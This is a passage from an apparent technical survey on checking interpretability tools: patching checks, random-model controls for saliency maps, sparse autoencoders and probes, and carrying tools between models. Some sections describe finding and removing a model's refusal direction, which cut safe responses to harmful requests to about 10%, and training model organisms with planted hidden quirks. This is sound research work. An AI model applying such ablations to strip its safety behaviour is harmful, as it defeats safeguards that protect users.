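A user can record which experts the model selects with and without the patch, at every later layer and token. If the selections differ, it helps to run the exact patch twice, once normally and once with the original selections forced. The difference between the two results is the effect of the routing change, which attribution patching can't estimate. The forced run is the fairer comparison for the gradient estimate, while the normal run shows what the model would do under the patch.

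### Checking estimates on a new model

Test the code first with a patch whose result is known. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing one prompt's state at every position of a layer with the other's must reproduce the other prompt's output exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved this for models in which each layer reads only the state left by the previous one (with parallel streams, that state includes all of them). Any difference beyond rounding means that the code is patching the wrong vector or that information bypasses the layer.

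The same pair of runs can also test attribution patching for completeness. The user adds up the estimates for all positions at that layer and compares the sum with the actual difference in score between the prompts. If the sum is only half the difference, the straight-line estimate is missing much of the effect. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, so a matching sum is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate than a mismatch is that they are wrong.

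Comparing some estimates with exact patches shows how far off they are, but the result depends on which components are compared. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. They ranked the neurons in a layer by estimated effect, divided the ranking into eight equal groups, and patched a random sample from each. They then added the sample's median error to the remaining estimates and patched the top-ranked neurons exactly. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with patching only top-ranked neurons for the same running time. On Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14–18%, with exact patches for only 1% of the neurons. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons did better than 16, and 128 gave no consistent further improvement. When they took the median error from the top-ranked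 neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

A correction learned on some prompts may not suit others. Zhang and colleagues' correction reduced the error in average effects over many prompts by 75–79% on factual questions but increased it by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. A random sample can miss rare, large errors. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and if four of them had badly wrong estimates, a random sample of 32 would miss all four about 36% of the time. To look for large effects the estimates missed, Kramár and colleagues patched many random groups of low-ranked components and compared the results with and without each component. This test relies on effects roughly adding up, so strong self-repair would make it less reliable.

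The last check is to repeat the exact patches with a different kind of replacement activation. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer activations from a contrasting prompt because the model produces these itself. Other common choices are zero, random noise and the average over many prompts. What the patch tests depends partly on the contrasting prompt. Swapping the two names in a sentence tests how the model chooses between them, while bringing in a random name also tests how the model recognises which names are in the text. A component that matters for one replacement may not matter for the other, and both results can be correct. An ablation supports a claim about the replacement the researcher used, as Joshi and colleagues argue, and doesn't by itself show that a behaviour has a unique location in the model.

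## Would the tool report the same thing about an untrained model?

The checks on gradients and patches compare one estimate with another on the same trained model, so they can't detect when a tool's output comes from the architecture or the input text. Running the tool on an untrained model, which has the same layers but random weights, can detect this. If the output barely changes when random weights replace the learned ones, it is not evidence of what the model learned.

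Getting a different result for an untrained model doesn't show that the tool explains the trained one. A checksum of the weights, for example, would differ for every model but wouldn't explain how any of them works.

### Two randomisation tests for saliency maps

The control became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that influence a classifier's answer, and researchers often judged these maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't depend on how convincing a map looks.

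In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights block by block, from the output layer down, until nothing learned was left, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

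Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies Guided Backprop's map by GradCAM's. The maps from these two methods stayed the same no matter how many of the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

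In maps from two other methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of weights had been randomized, but the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original maps. The outline stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have brightness $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. A trained network's gradient of $(0.5, -0.2, 0.8, -0.4)$ gives the map $(0, 0, 0.8, -0.4)$, and a random network's gradient of $(-0.3, 0.6, -0.7, 0.5)$ gives $(0, 0, -0.7, 0.5)$. Both maps are nonzero at the same two pixels because the other two are black.

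### The dispute over the tests

Critics accepted that a good method should respond to the weights, but argued that a method can fail these tests for other reasons, such as the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the relevant object for the trained network, and their maps for a random network looked different. Both methods passed, so the result was no reason to prefer one over the other.

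Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the similarity measure and to the order of randomisation. The tests often compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), where a lower score after randomisation counts as better. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Take variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$. If a map keeps half its structure, the covariance is 0.5 and the factor is 0.50. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, and the factor is 0.005. A method that outputs noise therefore gets an almost perfect score, which favours gradients because they are noisy in deep networks.

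The order matters because randomising from the top leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can, so a faithful map must mark that pixel irrelevant both before and after randomisation. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, preserve even more of the original computation. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. Transformers have a skip connection around every sublayer, so randomising one layer of a language model is a weak test.

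Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring parts of an image and recording how the classifier's score changed. On this test, Guided Backprop and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the three gradient methods that had outperformed them on the randomisation test.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure, randomises all the weights at once, and measures how much more complex the map becomes. A method that outputs noise for both models would show no increase in complexity, so it would no longer score best.

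The objections are strong reasons not to use the test to rank methods. They are weaker as a defense of a map that stays the same when every weight is random, because the user still can't learn anything about training from that map. The two-object images show that whether a method fails this way depends on the task, so a user needs to run the control on the kind of input they plan to study.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

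A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes an activation $x$ as a list of entries $z$ and then rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$:

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder decides which entries are active, and each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. In the basic version, $f$ sets negative values to zero and training minimises

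$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the entries. Other versions limit the number of active entries directly. The method assumes that activations are sparse sums of feature directions and that minimising the loss will find those directions. The loss doesn't depend on what the model does with the activation afterwards, so training can minimise it just as well on vectors from a model that computes nothing useful.

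The loss can even be lower for the wrong directions than for the true ones. Suppose two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, always occur together with strength 1, so the activation is $(1, 1)$. A dictionary with the two true directions needs two entries of 1, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with the single direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ rebuilds the activation just as well with one entry of 1.41, which gives a penalty of $1.41\lambda$.

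*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs could recover the 3,200 known directions used to build artificial activations. The activations had 100 coordinates, and about 20 directions were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real text, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true directions.

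### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a copy in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced each weight matrix
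- the same kind of copy with the trained embeddings and unembedding kept
- the trained model, but with fresh noise in place of each token's vector every time the token appeared

They then scored 100 entries from each SAE. For each entry, a language model read texts on which the entry was active and described what the texts had in common. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge which marks were right.

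On the largest model, the trained version and all three random versions scored similarly, while the version with fresh noise scored close to chance. Common measures of reconstruction also did not clearly separate the trained version from the random ones. The gap between trained and random versions was wider on the smallest models.

The noise version suggests why a random model can do so well. In the other versions, a word has the same starting vector wherever it appears, and random layers don't destroy that regularity. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one SAE entry responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". These entries are easy to describe and predict, but they reflect the text rather than anything the model learned.

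The mathematics is simple for a single matrix. If $z$ is a sparse list of the words or topics present, and $D$ holds a direction for each, then the input is $x = Dz$. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The output is a sum of new directions weighted by the same sparse list $z$, so an SAE can recover $z$. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a small random network with nonlinear layers makes its input look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

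Heap and colleagues also computed the entropy of each entry's activity over different tokens, and this measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. An entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, while in random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Some entries in the trained model responded to many tokens and were also easy to explain. An entry that responds to many unrelated tokens also has high entropy, so entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction and needs to be read together with the interpretability score.

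### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder at random values. A third trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. They included this third baseline because SAEs seemed to achieve most of their reconstruction before the directions had moved far.

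The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE has 73,728 entries, of which 160 were active on average. Probing measures how well the single best entry identifies a concept such as a profession, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing copies some entries from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and tests whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

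| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with its decoder kept near random scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual measures can't confirm that a dictionary is sound.

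The word "match" is too strong for some of these results. It relies on the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it leaves others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The SAE with a fixed random decoder scored 0.55, only slightly above that. At layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the trained ones, so a tie there is not evidence about whether training helped.

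The best-performing baseline is also not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.95 to the starting point still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a real feature. Under that requirement, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The experiment doesn't rule out that small learned adjustments account for much of the performance.

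### The case for sparse autoencoders

Some earlier work found clear differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare or tied to one token. If so, text statistics would do less to make a random model look interpretable.

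Another defence is that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of entries, so testing one entry at a time would be unfair. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing with the five best entries, and the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by 3–8%. They add that people usually label and steer single entries, a practice that would be undermined if entries worked only in groups. Both teams say their results are evidence against the measures but don't show that SAEs fail to learn real features.

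Other tests can still favour a learned dictionary. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts properties of clinical trials from a language model's activations, reports higher scores for SAE features than for the same number of random directions. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), an SAE detected a consistent effect of fine-tuning, but so did a dictionary of 32,768 random directions, so the paper doesn't describe the effect as a finding about SAE features. It used only one random dictionary, but that was enough to show that the detection didn't need a trained one. Agreement between SAEs with different random seeds may also be a sign of real features, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high interpretability scores on a random GPT-2 but no such agreement.

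MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares SAE features with a simpler baseline, the ordinary coordinates of the activation. The researcher proposes a variable in a simple algorithm, such as the carried 1 in 12 + 9, and uses each method to find the part of an activation that represents it. Replacing that part with its value from another sum should change the model's answer as the algorithm predicts. The benchmark covers four tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. SAE features did no better than the baseline, and distributed alignment search (DAS) did best.

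DAS has an advantage because it trains on examples of the variable, and it can find directions with exaggerated effects. The comparison with ordinary coordinates is stronger evidence against SAEs. The coordinates of a residual stream have no special meaning, so they serve as a baseline much like random directions, and a dictionary of the model's real features should easily outperform them.

### Control tasks for probes

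A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can succeed by memorising. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task for this, in which each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. For example, "dog" might always have label 3. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

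Suppose two probes try to identify parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Large network | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

The large network is slightly more accurate, but it could have got most of that accuracy by memorising words. The linear probe's result is better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the activations.

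A different control shuffles labels separately for every occurrence of a word, so "dog" might be label 3 in one sentence and label 1 in the next. Even a probe that recognises every word perfectly will then do no better than chance on new text. This control can expose leaks between training and test data, but it can't show whether the probe has memorised words.

A probe's selectivity doesn't show what training contributed. An untrained model also gives each word a consistent vector, and many words have only one part of speech, so a selective probe may do well on it too. Measuring what training contributed requires running the same probe on both the trained and untrained models.

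### Attention and embeddings without the meaning

*LLMs Explain't* applied controls to two other popular methods for finding meaning in a model. The first reads attention weights as relations between words, for example from "Labradoodle" to "dog". This assumes that the vector at a word's position still represents that word in later layers. But by the middle layers, the vectors had become mixtures of several positions and were much less similar to the original embeddings. The paper also shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. It gives no figures for how structured they looked, so this is more a warning against judging by eye than a measured result.

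The second method predicts human descriptions of a concept, such as "has fur", from BERT's embedding of the word. The table shows the scores for three sets of descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions preserves their sparsity but breaks their link to the concepts. The ceiling is the score from predicting a set of descriptions from itself.

| Descriptions | Real | Ceiling | Shuffled | Ceiling when shuffled |
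|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The table in *LLMs Explain't* shows that the shuffled descriptions scored 33–41% as high as the real ones, although the paper states that they scored nearly as well. They did better relative to their own ceiling, reaching 77% of it for McRae and about half for the other two. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a score of 0.30 on Binder can arise without any meaning, so only the part of a score above 0.30 is evidence about the embeddings.

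In another test, replacing correct categories (a dog is an animal) with random ones lowered the McRae score only from 0.25 to 0.23. But the other descriptions stayed correct, so we would expect a small drop if categories make up a small share of the descriptions.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked active by chance.

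*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar statistical controls, and proposes a test that works with any tool that produces a score. The user runs the tool on the trained model and on $B$ randomised versions, then computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised versions that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 randomised versions reaches the trained model's score, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, $p$ is 2/21, or about 0.095. Testing every layer of a 24-layer model at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about one false positive on average, so the results still need correcting for multiple tests, as in the salmon study.

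The paper's three experiments each compared the trained model with 100 randomised versions. Probes for whether a film review was positive easily beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer could their results be distinguished from those on the random models. For parts of speech, only the results at the middle layers could be. The third experiment used a probe on Pythia 160M to predict the locations of places. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers improved the prediction slightly, and their difference from the random layers was clear by the final layers.

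The probe shows that BERT contains information about sentiment. A probe can also do fairly well on a random network, because the network passes on the words it receives and words such as "awful" are enough to predict sentiment. Comparing BERT with random models shows how much the trained layers added.

The paper calls this test a low bar because several incompatible explanations can all beat a random model. Suppose a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit that keeps only A, only B or both reproduces the output perfectly. All three circuits would pass the test, and telling them apart takes further interventions, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0.

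### Choosing a null

A null is a version of the experiment in which the thing the user hopes to find is absent. A good null keeps everything else as similar as possible, so the choice of null depends on the claim being tested.

| Tool | Null | What an equal score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map or gradient attribution | Random weights in every layer | The map comes from the input or the architecture |
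| Probe, for what the layers add | Random layers with the trained embeddings kept | The property was already readable from the words |
| Probe, for memorising | A control task | The probe could have learned a label for each word |
| SAE, for overall quality | Shuffled weights | The statistics of the text explain the score |
| SAE, for a particular finding | Random directions with equally many active | The finding doesn't need the learned dictionary |
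| Steering vector | Random directions of equal length | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |
| Circuit found by patching | Random sets of equally many components | The chosen components aren't special |

Shuffling the entries within each weight matrix keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Fresh random weights can match the trained model less closely, because training changes the size of the weights. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, randomized copies that kept the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did. A shuffled model is therefore usually the stricter null. It is also easier to make when a new model's developer hasn't published the starting weights.

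Patching needs a different null because an untrained model can't do the task, so there is no correct answer for a patch to change. Some nulls work only for certain tools. For example, applying the same random rotation to every activation can't test a linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations will do exactly as well as before, with its weights rotated to match. The same rotation is informative for a tool that relies on particular coordinates, such as the logit lens or a list of important neurons.

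Refitting a probe on 20 random models takes little time, but Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE, so 20 random versions would take ten days. Comparing one trained SAE with one or two random baselines is more realistic, though it can show only that a score is easy to reach without training, not how often that happens.

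## Does a tool fitted to one training run hold for another?

Two models can run identical code and still have different weights. One may be a chat version of the other, or may come from a new random seed, a different training recipe or another company's data. Running a tool on an untrained model as a control shows whether the tool's output depends on training at all, but not how much it depends on the particular training run.

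The answer depends on whether the user wants to carry over a fitted object, a method or a conclusion. A fitted object is a set of numbers, such as a lens's matrices, an SAE or a steering vector. A method is the procedure that produces such an object, and the user can repeat it on the new model. A conclusion is a statement about the first model, such as that a certain SAE entry detects harmful requests. A fitted object can work on the new model even if the conclusions drawn from it on the first model are wrong for the new one.

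### From a base model to its chat version

Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Tools fitted to the base model often still work on the chat model. Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses on LLaMA 13B and applied them to Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of it. Using the base model's lenses added at most 0.3 bits per byte of text to their divergence from Vicuna's final output.

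In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues replaced a middle layer's activations in Mistral-7B-Instruct with an SAE's reconstruction of them. An SAE trained on the base model raised the chat model's prediction loss by 0.10, and one trained on the chat model raised it by 0.08. The gap in explained variance was wider, with 61% for the base model's SAE and 69% for the chat model's. SAEs also transferred from base to chat in Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual.

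These figures exclude the less than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. The transferred SAEs reconstructed those activations so badly that the errors would have dominated the averages. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed this, whereas training a new SAE takes 800 million tokens.

The failure on Gemma didn't recur on Gemma 2. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that an SAE trained on the base model raised loss by 0.863 on Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 on its chat version. The SAE's output was a rough substitute for the activations of both models, so the result shows only that the SAE was hardly any worse on the chat model. Researchers now rely on this kind of transfer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for instance, used an SAE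 with 2.1 million entries, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to study later versions of GPT-4o.

### The same dictionary with different active entries

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Drift* that the small effect of fine-tuning on activations does not fully explain why base SAEs transfer. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Most of the increase in unexplained variance came from the change of text: switching from ordinary text to chat text raised it by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%.

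They then looked at the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. The SAEs still captured much of what was new in the chat model's activations, but with different entries. The overlap (the number of entries active in both models divided by the number active in either) was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each SAE allows 100 active entries, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

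In a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues took one SAE trained on the base model and ranked its entries by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They ranked them once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, and only 5 of the top 64 entries appeared in both rankings. They then used each set of 64 to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's ranking cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, compared with about 70% for the one built from the base model's ranking. The SAE had transferred, but most of the "harmful request" entries picked out on the base model would have been the wrong ones for the chat model.

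An SAE with a good average loss can also reconstruct poorly the one direction a user cares about. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a base SAE for Gemma with a copy trained further on chats. Their losses were similar, but the base SAE's reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 for the chat SAE. At 0.86, about a quarter of the reconstructed vector's squared length lies outside the refusal direction, compared with 4% at 0.98. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs, suggests this may be because fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, while adding a few chat features that hardly affect next-token prediction.

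### A new seed for the SAE, or for the model

An SAE has its own random seed, separate from the model's. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model and data fixed and changed only the SAE's starting weights. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same entry in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, two SAEs shared 42% of their entries on Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

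Some of the entries that didn't match were still meaningful. One responded to words common in legal and formal writing, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for accuracy, though its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.27. The absence of an entry from an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each entry reappears across runs. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable entries contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable entries differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. About 8% of entries were still unstable even after 10 billion tokens of training. SAEs with the older penalty on total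 size had almost no unstable entries but explained less of the variance.

Changing the model's seed has a more drastic effect. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, used nine training runs of Pythia 70M with different seeds and applied one run's SAE to the others. From the second block onwards, the explained variance was negative at every internal layer, meaning the SAE reconstructed the activations worse than always guessing their average would. This would be expected if the residual stream has no preferred coordinate system, because nothing would then push separate runs towards the same coordinates.

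The post then fitted a rotation $R$ for each pair of runs, choosing the one that minimises

$$\|X_{\mathrm{new}}R - X_{\mathrm{old}}\|_F$$

where each row of $X_{\mathrm{new}}$ and $X_{\mathrm{old}}$ is an activation from the same token in the two runs. Rotating the activations before applying the SAE brought the explained variance back to between 0.85 and 0.99.

This evidence is not enough to support the title's claim that the features are universal. Random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94–0.98 on the same measure, so the rotation may have restored the score only by aligning the covariances. The post also reports that the decoder directions of different runs' SAEs match with an average cosine of 0.91–0.93 before any rotation. That is hard to reconcile with the random rotation it finds between runs, which in 512 dimensions would leave a direction almost perpendicular to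 its original one. Starting all the SAEs from the same random weights could explain the match. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection shared one seed, and they suspect this helped another team match features between layers.

Coordinates can also change within one run. An SAE transferred between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia run had an explained variance of −0.86 at layer 3, and a fitted rotation raised it to 0.73. This result comes from one layer of one run, and the post calls it the most doubtful part of the work.

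### Carrying a tool across 110 pairs of models

A rotation only works between models of the same width. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used a more general linear map to carry tools between 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Counting each direction separately, that gives 110 pairs. They published the study in November 2026. For each pair, they did the following:

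1. Run the source and target models on the same unlabelled prompts, and record the residual vector at the last token, scaled to length 1.
2. Subtract each model's average vector. With the source's vectors as the rows of $X$ and the target's as the rows of $Y$, compute the map by ridge regression, where $\lambda$ is a penalty on large entries:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

3. Pass the source activations that define the tool through the map and rebuild the tool from the results. For refusal, these activations come from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and the tool is the difference between the two averages.
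4. Use the rebuilt tool on the target and compare it with a tool made in the target itself:

$$\mathrm{recovery} = \frac{E_{\mathrm{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\mathrm{own}} - E_0}$$

Here $E$ is the measured effect and $E_0$ is its value without any tool. If the target's own direction raises refusal of harmless prompts from 0% to 80% and the carried-over direction raises it to 43%, the recovery is 54%.

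The other two tools only read activations. One ranks candidate answers to a question by how correct they look, and was tested on ARC (school science questions) and TruthfulQA. The second is a probe that detects whether a film review is positive. In the table, the first three columns of results show recovery and the last shows the probe's accuracy. The targets' own probes were 90% accurate.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Reviews |
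|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 82% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like the tool's | 102% | 88% | 98% | 90% |
| The same, but with the added prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 89% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 58% |
| Ordinary questions, carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 48% |

The last row is the most informative control. A map that turned any source direction into refusal would have scored well on it, but the random direction had no effect. Random directions chosen in the target, including ones perpendicular to its own refusal direction, recovered at most 1%. So the effect depends on which direction the user carries over. Armstrong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Syed in which random directions changed behaviour about as much as the mapped one, so this control can fail.

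They explain the differences between maps by coverage, meaning how much the prompts used for fitting vary along the tool's direction. Along a single direction, let $s$ be the sum of the squared entries of $X$. Ridge regression then carries a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the tool. If $s$ is nine times $\lambda$, the fraction is 0.9, and if the prompts don't vary along that direction at all, it is zero. The general score, which needs no labels from the target, is

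$$c = \frac{\|\delta S\|}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad S = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X$$

where $\delta$ is the source tool, written as a row. When $c$ was at least 0.95, refusal recovery averaged 99%, and when it was below 0.8, the average was 4%. Topic alone doesn't guarantee coverage. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the tool reads a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map had no such examples.

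The 102% should be interpreted cautiously because fitting prompts that include harmful and harmless instructions already contain the target's own difference between the two groups. A direction built in the target from 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97%, so carrying the refusal direction over saves no labelling. The 54% is a better measure of what carries over when the user has no prompts about the behaviour. The evidence of shared structure is stronger for the reading tools. Without labels, the best direction that Armstrong and colleagues could build in the target recovered −14% on ARC, while the carried direction recovered 88%.

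They didn't test SAEs or circuits, but in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps to move SAE weights between models of different sizes, and proposed training an SAE on a small model first to save computation on a larger one.

### Refitting the method with old settings

Refitting avoids mismatched coordinates, but users often keep the settings that worked on the first model. Armstrong and colleagues built a separate refusal direction for each model and added it at three depths. For some of the models, the table shows the highest share of harmless prompts each refused across five strengths.

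| Model | A quarter of the way up | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Looking for a refusal direction halfway through the layers is a sensible default that works for Qwen2.5 7B but not for Qwen2.5 72B. A user who tried only that depth would have concluded that the 72B model has no refusal direction.

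Preprocessing can matter as much. In Phi-3-mini, removing a refusal direction computed from raw activations left the model refusing 13% of harmful prompts. When Armstrong and colleagues scaled the activations to length 1 before computing the direction, removing it left the model refusing 81%.

### Planted behaviours and the training that planted them

To test whether a tool can find hidden behaviour, researchers often train a model, called a model organism, to have a known quirk. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues studied how much a tool's success depends on how the quirk was trained in. They made 61 model organisms from two base models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

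Six of the seven training methods fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, documents about the quirk, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without unrelated data. The seventh added the quirk during the DPO stage of OLMo's original training. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, with most rates within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's. A tool's success therefore couldn't depend much on how strong the behaviour was.

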